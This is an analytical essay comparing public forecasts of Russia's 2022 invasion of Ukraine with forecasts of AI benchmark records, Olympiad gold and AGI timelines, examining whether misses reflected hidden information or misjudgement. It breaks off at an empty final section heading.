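Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, after months of satellite images, troop counts and official warnings pointing to an attack. The forecasts usually cited as a success of forecasting from public evidence come mostly from Metaculus, a forecasting site without trading, and the few real-money market prices were less accurate. Forecasters were much better at predicting that the war would start than how it would go.

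### Ten weeks of warnings

On 11 December 2021 Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022) gives the community prediction on five dates. For each date, the table adds some of what the public knew by then, the odds (the chance of an invasion divided by the chance of no invasion) and the forecast's Brier score.

| Date | What the public knew | Community prediction | Odds | Brier score |
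|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December | 70,000 to 90,000 Russian troops near the border; US reports of a plan to use 175,000; no agreement when Biden and Putin spoke on 7 December | 35% | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 18 January | About 100,000 troops near the border; US–Russian talks under way | 52% | 1.08 | 0.23 |
| 12 February | More urgent US warnings the day before | 65% | 1.86 | 0.12 |
| 19 February | Reports of units in attack positions; satellite images of a new bridge in Belarus, near the border; Biden "convinced" that Putin had decided to attack | 75% | 3.0 | 0.06 |
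| 22 February | Putin's announcement the day before that he was sending "peacekeepers" into eastern Ukraine | 89% | 8.1 | 0.01 |

The December troop figures come from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021), an archived INFER question page.

The odds rose by a factor of 15 between the first date and the last. They doubled in the first five weeks and rose by a factor of 2.7 in the last three days. New evidence should multiply the odds of an event by how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't, so the forecasters were treating ten weeks of news as about 15 times more likely if Russia was going to invade than if it was bluffing or undecided.

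Whether a factor of 15 was reasonable depends on how well a government can fake preparations for an invasion. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them. But in a discussion between two forecasters for 80,000 Hours (2022), the superforecaster Robert de Neufville said that this time Russia was also moving blood supplies and changing its rules on conscripts. A bluff has less need of such details, so they are better evidence than the number of tanks. The host, Rob Wiblin, had thought nobody could tell a bluff from a real threat until troops crossed the border, because a bluff has to look real. If that were entirely true, the preparations would have been no evidence of an invasion.

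The forecast was very good by the eve of the invasion, and it changed by only 11 points when Russia attacked. Over the whole ten weeks, though, its average Brier score was about 0.24, assuming it moved in straight lines between the listed dates. That is hardly better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every day. However, 50% is a high starting estimate for a rare event. Russia had sent troops into a neighbouring country against its government's will in roughly two of the previous thirty years, 2008 and 2014. A forecaster who relied only on that frequency would have said 7% and scored 0.87.

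A forecast can also be useful when it is far from certain. *Forecasting Newsletter* (2022) quotes a Metaculus user who moved from Kyiv to Lviv on 13 February entirely because of the site's estimates and discussion. The community prediction had been 65% the day before.

### Whether the forecast dipped in January

Metaculus describes its forecast as "steadily increasing", but it lists no values between 18 January and 12 February. Astral Codex Ten gives the Metaculus forecast as 44% on 31 January and 49% on 2 February, both below the 52% that Metaculus lists for mid-January.

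The community may really have become more hopeful while diplomats were talking. Clay Graubard, who runs the forecasting site Global Guessing and was Wiblin's other guest, put the chance of an invasion at 62% on 1 January. He lowered it that month because the United States seemed to be taking Russia's concerns seriously and there was an effort to revive a peace process for eastern Ukraine. By the start of February he thought these efforts had failed and had raised his forecast to 88%.

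Alternatively, Astral Codex Ten may have quoted the Metaculus Prediction, the site's forecast that gives more weight to forecasters with better records. On 18 February it stood at 65%, while the community prediction was 79%. A commenter on *Predicting a global catastrophe* (RomanS, 2022) also recalls that the Metaculus Prediction was below 50% when the community prediction was above 50%. The weighting therefore made the forecast of this event worse.

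The site's scoring suggests that at least some of the dip was real. Metaculus' *Will Russia invade Ukrainian territory before 2023?* (2021) gives the community a score of −6.1, on a logarithmic scale where answering 50% throughout scores zero. A forecast that moved in straight lines between the five listed dates would have had a positive score. The community prediction must therefore have been below those lines at times, though this could have been in December or late January.

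### Evidence that a government chose to publish

Much of the most useful evidence was public only because governments released it. *The Russia-Ukraine War* (Cohen and O'Brien, 2024) calls the invasion "a shock but not a surprise", because Western intelligence agencies had detected signs of an attack from late 2021 and published their conclusions. The agencies published them partly to deter Russia and partly to strengthen Western resolve.

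When the US government made its warnings more urgent on 11 February, forecasts on several platforms jumped. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, ignored the warning that day because he couldn't work out what evidence it was based on. The forecasters who responded were trusting officials who had seen evidence they had not. Several well-known journalists refused to trust those officials because US intelligence had been wrong before. Inside knowledge thus reached the forecasts through official statements, without any insider having to trade.

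Surveys of international relations scholars allow a rough comparison with Russia's 2014 seizure of Crimea, which gave much less warning. Russia used unmarked troops, many from a base it already had there. Good Authority reports that a poll of 905 scholars closed on 27 February 2014, the day before Russian forces controlled Sevastopol airport. Only 14% expected Russia to intervene militarily.

The same research project polled 362 scholars between 16 December 2021 and 27 January 2022, according to Common Dreams (2023). This time 56% expected Russia to use force against Ukraine in the next year, 20% did not and 24% didn't know. The difference fits the view that public evidence improves forecasts, but there are other reasons for it. The later question covered a whole year, and by then scholars had seen Russia attack Ukraine once.

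The scholars who said yes may also have had something smaller in mind. Marginal Revolution's *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine* notes that the wording would have covered a limited action and that the pollsters never mentioned a full-scale invasion. Timofeev (2022), in *Why Experts Believed an Armed Conflict with Ukraine Would Never Happen*, recalls that most experts in Russia and abroad thought a full-scale operation extremely unlikely, which is compatible with the poll if the scholars who said yes expected a limited action.

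### How the platforms compared

The large exchanges had no contract on the invasion. Global Guessing's *Interlude* found only two real-money markets on it. One was at Insight Prediction, which had just opened to the public, and the other was at Futuur, which had few users. Polymarket offered a contract on whether the American and Russian foreign ministers would meet in February.

The other platforms each asked something slightly different:

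| Platform | What had to happen | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Russia invades Ukrainian territory | End of 2022 | 89% on 22 February |
| INFER | At least 50,000 Russian troops enter Ukraine, counting the separatist areas but not Crimea | End of 2022 | 89% at the end |
| Good Judgment Open | NATO or a member accuses Russia's forces of invading | 31 May 2022 | 100% at the end |
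| Manifold (play money) | Russia invades Ukraine | End of February 2022 | 36% on 14 February, about 50% just before the invasion |

Two of these figures are worth little as forecasts. INFER settled its question on 28 February, so its final 89% may include forecasts made after the invasion began. The Good Judgment Open question, whose wording comes from Nick-Nolan (2021), *Between 30 December 2021 and 31 May 2022, will NATO*, closed on the morning of 24 February, after the invasion had begun.

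Most of Manifold's apparent error may come from its earlier deadline. Astral Codex Ten judged Manifold the worst of the four, but Manifold's traders were betting on an invasion by the end of February, while Metaculus's forecasters were predicting one by the end of the year. Manifold's *Will Ukraine fulfill its obligations with respect to Donetsk and Luhansk Oblast* lists prices for both deadlines, 39% for February and 63% for all of 2022. If the same ratio held on 14 February, Manifold's 36% for the month corresponds to about 58% for the year, which is within the range of 48% to 60% that the main platforms gave that day.

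The two prices imply that Manifold's traders placed more than a third of the chance of an invasion after February. They evidently didn't accept the common argument that the deadlines hardly mattered because Russia couldn't keep so many troops in the field indefinitely and so would invade soon or not at all.

Graubard charted the larger platforms' forecasts together and called the result "not the forecasting community's finest hour". Astral Codex Ten read the chart as showing that INFER's forecast drifted upwards and barely reacted to news, while Good Judgment's superforecasters reacted most. According to RomanS, Metaculus gave a higher probability than Good Judgment almost throughout, though a commenter noticed that Good Judgment reached 99% slightly sooner. According to Astral Codex Ten, it was unclear how much of Metaculus's lead came from the wording of its question.

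### The real-money price

Insight Prediction's price was the furthest from the outcome. On 14 February its contract implied a 22% chance of an invasion, with a reported $93,000 invested, and on the eve of the attack it implied 78%. The February gap between its price and Metaculus's 65% shouldn't last on an exchange with plenty of careful traders, because anyone who accepted Metaculus's forecast could have expected to nearly triple their money by buying at 22 cents.

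Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) reproduces an explanation of the error by Insight's founder, the economist Douglas Campbell. He said that one large trader had bought most of the contracts against an invasion, and possibly all of those left at the end. The site had only a handful of other traders, so nobody outweighed him. Campbell also blamed himself for not moving the price, and said that people who had made $20,000 could have made $200,000.

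Traders also had reason to doubt that they would be paid. Astral Codex Ten's author found the price too strange to trust and didn't invest, and *Forecasting Newsletter* warned that both real-money sites could conceivably be scams. A trader who put the chance of invasion at 65% would still have expected to gain by paying 22 cents, unless she thought there was less than about a one-in-three chance that Insight would pay out. Some people may well have had that much doubt about such an obscure site.

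The newsletter's author disagreed with Graubard's harsh verdict, partly because his own group of forecasters had won $20,000 on Insight. Some forecasters were right, then, but they could win that much only because Insight's price was wrong. People also settled at least $444,000 in private bets on the invasion, more than the nearly $400,000 that Insight's contract drew in total. Everyone had access to the same public evidence, so the gap between Insight and Metaculus supports the view that thin and untrusted markets produce poor prices.

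### Individual forecasters and pundits

Graubard was the most accurate forecaster for whom there is a dated record. He put the chance of an invasion above 90% by 12 February and at 99% or more by the 20th or 21st. At the peak he spent eight or nine hours a day on the question. He credits his success to having a theory of what each side wanted and would accept, because he then knew what to look for, such as whether Ukraine would grant autonomy to the separatist regions or Washington would make concessions on European security. He thinks people without such a theory were searching a large volume of news for any sign of a bluff.

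He wondered afterwards whether it was worth spending 40 hours to move his forecast from 96% to 99%, which improved his Brier score by 0.0015. De Neufville thought 99% was risky in any case, because forecasters can't rule out possibilities they haven't thought of.

De Neufville himself said in January that Russia probably wouldn't invade, because invading didn't make sense for it. He now regards this as mirror imaging, the mistake of assuming that other people see a situation as you do. The public evidence was already strong in January, but he says he wasn't following it closely. He changed his mind in February as the preparations became more detailed.

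Among the pundits whom Astral Codex Ten graded, the journalist Matthew Yglesias put the chance of an invasion at 40% in January. The political writer Richard Hanania put it at 65% on 2 February, when Metaculus was at 49%, and at 95% just before the war. The military strategist Edward Luttwak ruled an invasion out because "Putin is not a fool". A poll that RomanS cites found that only 35% of people in Ukraine believed, three days before the invasion, that Russia would invade.

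One event is weak evidence of who forecasts better. At the start of February, Graubard gave an invasion an 88% chance, while the Metaculus forecast was 49%. The ratio of those probabilities favours his judgement by a factor of only 1.8. For Hanania, who gave 65%, the factor is 1.3.

### Eight per cent for troops in Kyiv

Forecasters did much worse at predicting how far the war would reach. As late as 11 February, the Metaculus forecast for Russian troops entering Kyiv in 2022 was reportedly only 8%. Two weeks later, on the night of 25 February, Russian forces entered the city's downtown, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Conflict Update 9*.

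The 8% doesn't fit well with other forecasts from the same days. In mid-February, the forecasts Graubard had collected put the chance of an invasion at 48% or more, and the chance that Russia would take Kyiv if it invaded at about 30%. Together these imply at least a 14% chance that Russia would take the city, and the chance of its army entering the city can't be lower than that. Different people may have answered the questions, and the US warnings of 11 February had raised the forecasts in between. Even so, forecasters seem not to have applied their beliefs about an invasion to the question about Kyiv, and this can be explained without assuming they lacked some hidden fact.

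The 8% forecast has no official score, because Metaculus' *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* resolved as ambiguous. Doubts about the rules had already affected the forecasts. On 21 March, the question stood at 92% on Metaculus, while a nearly identical one stood at 52% on Insight. The only difference Astral Codex Ten could find was that Insight required two media reports and Metaculus required one.

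### Whether Kyiv would fall

Once the war began, forecasters overcorrected. Metaculus asked whether Kyiv would fall by 1 April, defined as Russia controlling six of the city's ten districts. The forecast reached 90% on the first day of the war, but Russia never took the city.

| Date | Chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February (highest) | 90% | 0.81 |
| 28 February | 69% | 0.48 |
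| 14 March | 14% | 0.02 |
| 21 March | 2% | 0.0004 |

On 28 February, Manifold's traders gave 54% to a similar question with looser rules. Real-money traders did no better at first. Volodymyr Zelensky was still Ukraine's president on 22 April, but Polymarket's traders had put the chance of that as low as 12% early in the invasion and at 42% on 28 February.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022) described as puzzling that Metaculus's probability of Kyiv falling dropped almost every day, since a good forecast shouldn't move in a predictable direction. A commenter pointed out that the passing of time explains part of the drop. If the city faced the same risk of falling each day, a 69% chance with 32 days left would become 48% with 18 days left. The forecast on 14 March was 14%, so the odds had dropped by a further factor of nearly 6.

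The steady fall in the Metaculus median may reflect news about the fighting, but forecasters may also have been too slow to accept that news. Old forecasts can also slow the median's fall, because they still count while new ones come in lower. However, Polymarket's odds on Zelensky moved in a similarly steady way, and a market price doesn't include old forecasts.

By 26 February, two days before Metaculus's forecast of 69%, the Institute for the Study of War had concluded that Russia's attempt to isolate Kyiv quickly and force the government to surrender had failed. But it also warned that Russia's forces remained much larger and would probably bombard more heavily, so a high forecast was still defensible.

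Forecasts for other cities took longer to change. Metaculus asked whether at least three of six cities (Kyiv, Odesa, Lviv, Mariupol, Kharkiv and Kherson) would fall by 1 June, and only Kherson and Mariupol did. The forecast was 71% on 28 February, 70% on 14 March, 53% on 21 March and 5% by 18 April, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022).

### What outsiders could see of each army

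Graubard notes that before the war the public saw Russian equipment moving to the border but almost nothing of how Ukraine was mobilising. Satellite images can show how many vehicles an army has, but not its morale or whether it has enough fuel. On 1 March, Meyer (2022) reported in Fortune that satellite images showed a 40-mile Russian convoy heading for Kyiv, alongside many reports of Russian supply problems and strong Ukrainian resistance. The convoy was probably the most visible evidence of the whole war, and it wrongly suggested that Russia would take Kyiv.

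This supports the view that forecasts suffer when the deciding facts are hidden. Some of the facts were hidden from nearly everyone. De Neufville mentions that the US government, despite its intelligence, supposedly expected Kyiv to fall within four days. Western help, including intelligence about where Russia would strike, also turned out to be much greater than Graubard had expected. Traders could not have found out in January how far Western governments would go, and the governments themselves may not have decided before the invasion.

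But much of the evidence about Ukraine's strength was public. Its army had been modernising since 2014 and had spent eight years fighting in the east. De Neufville says he could have worked this out somewhat better, but that he accepted the experts' consensus because he knew too little to judge it. Wiblin's impression was that few people thought about what would happen after an invasion because nearly all the attention had gone to whether Russia would invade. Luttwak had argued repeatedly before the war that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine, an argument anyone could have checked against published troop counts.

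Luttwak correctly expected the fighting to be difficult for Russia, but he wrongly predicted that Putin would not invade because he assumed Putin could see the difficulty too. Hanania and the Russian nationalist writer Anatoly Karlin expected Russia to attack, partly because they thought it was strong, and then underestimated the resistance. After a quick search, Astral Codex Ten found no pundit who had predicted both the invasion and how hard Ukraine would fight.

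## Whether surprising AI results lacked warning or were misjudged

When an AI score exceeds the forecasts, the work behind it may have been secret, or forecasters may have seen the evidence and discounted it. Telling these apart requires checking what was public on the date of each forecast, just as judging forecasts of the invasion of Ukraine requires checking which troop counts were public at the time.

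### The MATH record of June 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the record scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a company that pays people based on how accurate their probabilities turn out to be. They had until the end of September to forecast what the records would be on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

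| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the system) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Something Something v2 (actions in short videos) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |

The image and video results fell within the range the forecasters thought plausible, but the other two did not. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, quotes Steinhardt as saying those two were in "the far right tail" of the forecasts.

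The forecasters expected the record MATH score to rise from 6.9% when they started to 52% in June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Their forecasts for 2022 and 2025 both imply that the score's log-odds would rise by about 0.67 a year. Google's Minerva model then raised the record's log-odds by 2.6 in one step, equal to nearly four years of progress at that pace.

Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been almost six points too high, and people might now cite MATH as an example of forecasters overestimating progress. The size of the miss is therefore weak evidence that 12.7% was a foolish central guess.

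The forecasters' ranges are easier to fault, because they gave a score near 50% almost no chance. Only a couple of models had attempted MATH, so nobody knew much about what a serious effort would achieve. Outsiders couldn't have known about Minerva, but there was public evidence that scores on new benchmarks sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, an earlier test of language models, the record went from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication.

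The forecast ranges were too narrow partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a range people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that his 90% range would have included the MMLU result if the interface had been better. For MATH, he thought the result would very likely still have been above his 95th percentile.

As another check, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the MATH record for 2026. Their tool allowed ranges of any shape. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the record would be above 50.3%, and Google reached that score four years early. AI researchers would probably have done no better. Steinhardt himself had thought the Hypermind forecasts for MATH were too high, and at least one person had told his group that the benchmark was pointless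 because it was so far beyond what models could do.

### Forecasts made after the jump

In July 2022, Steinhardt published forecasts of the record MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023, with his reasons. The MATH record rose to 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU record was at the 66th. Metaculus's community prediction was about as accurate. Steinhardt had expected larger models, more fine-tuning and better step-by-step reasoning to raise scores, and most of the improvement came from changes he had listed. He overlooked that larger models would also train on more data. Two results are too few to establish that he is a good forecaster, but he got close to both using published papers.

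Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August, a month longer, and again put MMLU far too low. Before the question closed, Steinhardt pointed out that their median was 72.5%, while combining the best results of two published models, Minerva and Chinchilla, would already have given 74.2%. They were forecasting a lower score for the following June than existing methods could probably reach that summer. This is much better evidence of misjudgement than the miss on MATH, because the papers were available to everyone.

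Some of the relevant information was also secret. GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released, went on to set the MMLU record. One participant in both Hypermind's contest and a separate tournament that year later said they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Someone with that knowledge could have corrected most of the error, but a forecaster with only the published papers could still have corrected some of it, as Steinhardt and the Metaculus users showed.

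In a later Metaculus question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the record by the start of 2025. The community prediction finished at 95%, and the result was 94.8%. But by then forecasters could look up nearly all the scores that would count, so the close match is weak evidence that they could foresee progress well in advance.

### Metaculus's AGI date in April 2022

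Metaculus has a question on when the first "weakly general" AI will appear, meaning a single system that can pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a US college entrance exam and play video games, among other things. For about a year the median date had been in the 2040s. In April 2022 the median dropped to 2033 within a week, according to Astral Codex Ten, which called this the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

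Just before the drop, OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from descriptions, and Google presented PaLM, a large language model. The Chinchilla paper, also released just before the drop, found that developers had been training their models inefficiently and could probably get better results from the same computing power.

Three results led forecasters to cut their median expected wait from about 20 years to about 10. If the chance of success is the same every year, this roughly doubles the yearly chance, from 3.4% to 6.7%.

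Chinchilla is the best justification for a large change in forecasts, since it gave people a reason to expect cheaper progress. DALL-E 2 and PaLM are weaker reasons for one. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten thought there had been four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. A forecaster who expects a result like that every couple of years should already have allowed for the next one.

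He also suspected an information cascade, in which people adopt one another's opinions without new evidence. Many of Metaculus's AI forecasters read the website LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, had just published a very gloomy essay. The essay had almost no new information about dates. An earlier debate on the site had moved a related Metaculus forecast by a few percentage points, so a larger effect is possible.

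The forecast date had been 2033 in 2020 before it drifted later, so the drop in April 2022 returned it to where it had been two years before. This looks more like forecasters changing their minds than always having expected too little progress. Nobody can score the forecasts until the question resolves, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* argues that forecasters can't be calibrated on AGI directly. It recommends scoring them on milestones six months to two years away.

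### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament took place in 2022 and brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts, then tried to change one another's minds. Of the 172 questions, 38 had settled when the organisers reported the results in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The participants had given the AI results these chances:

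| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Some of the superforecasters' early forecasts missed public evidence. In the first stage, when the median forecast date was in July 2022, they gave a 95% chance that the MATH record in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, though Minerva had already scored 50.3%. Some of them probably hadn't heard about Minerva's result, which was only days or weeks old, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament. One participant cited Steinhardt's account of the Hypermind miss as a warning not to underestimate progress again. Even after raising its forecasts, the group gave the eventual MATH result less than a 10% chance.

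The experts' better record on AI may reflect a tendency to expect fast progress in their own field rather than greater knowledge. Experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

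Individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts made them much more accurate. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly.

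The rules would have worked less well on MATH. A forecast of no change made after Minerva would have stayed at 50% while the record climbed past 90%. Extending the latest rise, a jump of 2.6 in log-odds in one year, would also have misled forecasters, giving 93% for June 2023 when the record was 69.6%.

### Eight per cent for an Olympiad gold

Of these surprises, the Olympiad result has the longest record of dated forecasts. In late 2021 and early 2022, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, publicly compared their forecasts of whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave it an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

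Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. He doubled it within days, without any news about AI, after looking at old Olympiad problems and the scores needed for a medal. He saw that machines could probably solve some types of problem, such as geometry and certain inequalities, and that these might be enough in a lucky year. He later said in the comments on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he had made the typical mistake of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in his own field. The old problems were public, so this part of his error was a misjudgement. He attributed the larger part to progress in mathematics being near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

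Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. None did, though one came close. In 2024 Google's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which almost no contestant managed, but it failed problem 3. Christiano's rules counted problem 3 as the hardest when it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, as they were that year. In 2025 every system failed problem 6. A year later Planned Obsolescence reported several perfect scores, so his forecast would have been wrong if it had covered one more Olympiad.

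Traders on Manifold, the play-money market, became much more confident in 2024 after Google's AlphaProof and a companion geometry system solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal. The price of the contract on the two men's forecasts jumped twice around the news, by 20 and 30 points, and in early 2025 it traded at 81 to 85%. By then traders were also discussing OpenAI's new reasoning models and a February report that Google's geometry system could solve 84% of the Olympiad's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024.

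The price had fallen to 45% by 12 July 2025, three days before the contest, according to a saved copy of the page. The other Manifold contract, which accepted press reports and stood at 44% on 1 July, had also been higher. Traders commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* mention prices of 63% and 70% at other times. A forecast of an invasion should fall as days pass without one, but an Olympiad takes place on fixed dates, so the passing of time can't explain this drop.

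Some of the public evidence was discouraging. In March leading language models had scored below 5% on the USAMO, the American contest that feeds into the Olympiad, because they were bad at writing complete proofs, though a newer Google model scored about 25% within weeks. Google had also said very little about AlphaProof since 2024. Traders may have given the discouraging evidence too much weight, as people did with the Russian convoy outside Kyiv. Their forecasts became less accurate as the event approached. A forecast of 82% in the spring would have had a Brier score of 0.03, and the forecast of 45% in July had a score of 0.30.

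The move from 82% to 45% and then to a Yes doesn't prove that the forecasters were irrational. By Augenblick and Rabin's measure of belief movement, it totals about 0.44, three times what a rational forecaster at 82% should expect. But a rational forecaster's total could be that large up to a third of the time.

Forecasters on Metaculus were less confident than Manifold's traders had been in early 2025, partly because their questions required a publicly available or open-source model. By March 2025, Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad* had a median of November 2025, which implied slightly less than an even chance of gold at that summer's contest, but only 15 people had answered. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had 284 forecasters and a median of 2026. The models that won gold in July were not open-source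 or publicly available, so these medians were not forecasts of that result.

### Why the result surprised OpenAI's researchers

OpenAI announced its gold-level score on 19 July 2025. In a message that Willison reproduces, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that staff at a leading laboratory usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that this result, which used newly developed techniques, was "a surprise even to many researchers at OpenAI". If so, even OpenAI employees trading on a prediction market would have struggled to forecast it much earlier.

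Epoch AI's assessment seems to contradict this. It argued in August that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve. It cited difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which run from about 5 for an easy problem to 50 for an extremely hard one. Chen rated the five problems between 5 and 25. In May Google had announced that an unreleased version of its Gemini model had solved a USAMO problem rated 30. A version of Gemini already on sale also solved the Olympiad problem rated 25 when researchers gave it several attempts.

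These accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a model that has once solved a problem of a certain difficulty may still fail to solve five in a row with one submission each. If a model has an 80% chance on each problem and the chances are independent, it solves all five 33% of the time. That rises to 59% with a 90% chance on each problem, and to 77% with a 95% chance. Epoch AI agrees that reliability was the real achievement. Outsiders knew roughly how hard a problem the models could solve, but not how reliable the unreleased models had become.

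Epoch AI's forecast shows how easy it is to overstate in hindsight what was foreseeable. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI (2025) used only public evidence to put the chance of gold for AlphaProof at 70%, provided that Google released its results, which was well above Manifold's price. It gave a general-purpose language model a 60% chance of solving three problems, but only a 5% chance of either solving problem 3 or 6 or finding a really creative solution. Within days, language models from two companies solved five problems, the number needed for gold in most years. The forecast had implied at most a 5% chance of a language model doing so, because any five of the six problems include problem 3 or 6.

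Luck helped the models. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hard ones, but Chen rated the 2025 one only 25. In Chen's ratings, which go back to 2000, only one other Olympiad had five problems rated 25 or lower. With a more typical set of problems, the same models might have missed gold, and Manifold's 45% would have looked sensible. Neither the forecasters in 2022 nor OpenAI could have known which problems the organisers would choose.

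### The Olympiad and Ukraine at the same lead times

Metaculus gave the invasion of Ukraine roughly a 50% chance about three weeks beforehand, and Manifold's traders gave an AI winning Olympiad gold a 44% chance eighteen days before OpenAI's announcement. The two forecasts were further apart closer to the events. Metaculus was at 65% twelve days before the invasion, while Manifold was at about 45% a week before the announcement. But Metaculus and Manifold are different kinds of source. Manifold's own contract on the invasion stood at 36% ten days before it happened, although that contract covered only February.

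So until the last week or two, forecasters weren't clearly worse at predicting the Olympiad result than the invasion. The invasion forecasts then improved quickly because troops moved into attack positions and officials announced it publicly. Nothing comparable happened before the Olympiad. Contestants sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, and for a few days afterwards only the companies knew how their models had done. This is the strongest evidence from the Olympiad that accuracy depends on public information, but it concerns a very short period.

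The tournament forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% came nearly three years before the July 2025 result. People often compare them with the 89% that Metaculus gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine two days before it began in February 2022, which is not a very fair comparison because the lead times are so different. A forecaster relying only on how often Russia had sent troops into its neighbours would have given about 19% for another such attack within three years, and less for an attack on Ukraine in particular. The invasion would have seemed to surprise her almost as much as the 2025 result surprised the AI experts.

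### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Two of its benchmark forecasts went out of date almost immediately.

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the highest score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, five years ahead of that forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially.

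That may be right, but the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Before that, the four leading models had solved one each, covering three different problems. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20. A lucky record is more likely than that, because several companies enter models and only the best score counts. The panel didn't have GPT-5.2's score, but OpenAI had released the model on 11 December, nine days before the survey closed, so anyone could test it.

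The second case is the median expert's forecast that METR's time horizon for 80% success would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that on 8 May METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the expected progress had therefore happened before the survey closed on 11 May. The forecast could still be accurate, but only if there were little further improvement for more than seven months.

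Outsiders could have questioned the panel's longer forecasts without knowing about Mythos. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks only by 2030. The same group's forecast for the end of 2026 implied that the record would double roughly every seven months. At that pace, it would have gone from 1.5 hours to eight in about 17 months, or by the autumn of 2027. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, because different people can be the median on different questions, but the experts as a group seem to have expected a sharp slowdown that wasn't visible in METR's published scores. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much smaller slowdown. On this question, they expected faster progress than the experts did, reversing the pattern from the 2022 tournament.

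*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts. People with access to the same papers and scores can disagree that much only if they interpret them differently or if some know things the others don't. Most of the forecasts were far below those of the heads of AI laboratories.

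The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. That is much later than Metaculus's date of 2033 for weakly general AI, but the two definitions differ greatly. The panel's AGI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as they do. The panel's forecast is also for when most panelists will agree that such a system exists.

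*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objects to similar wording in another of the panel's questions. Panelists had to predict what share of the panel would call progress by 2030 slow, moderate or rapid, and the institute reported the answers as probabilities. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be moderate but thinks a fifth of her colleagues will call it rapid. She should answer 20% for rapid, even though she thinks it has no chance. This problem doesn't affect the two benchmark forecasts, which depend on published scores.

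### How many separate misses there were

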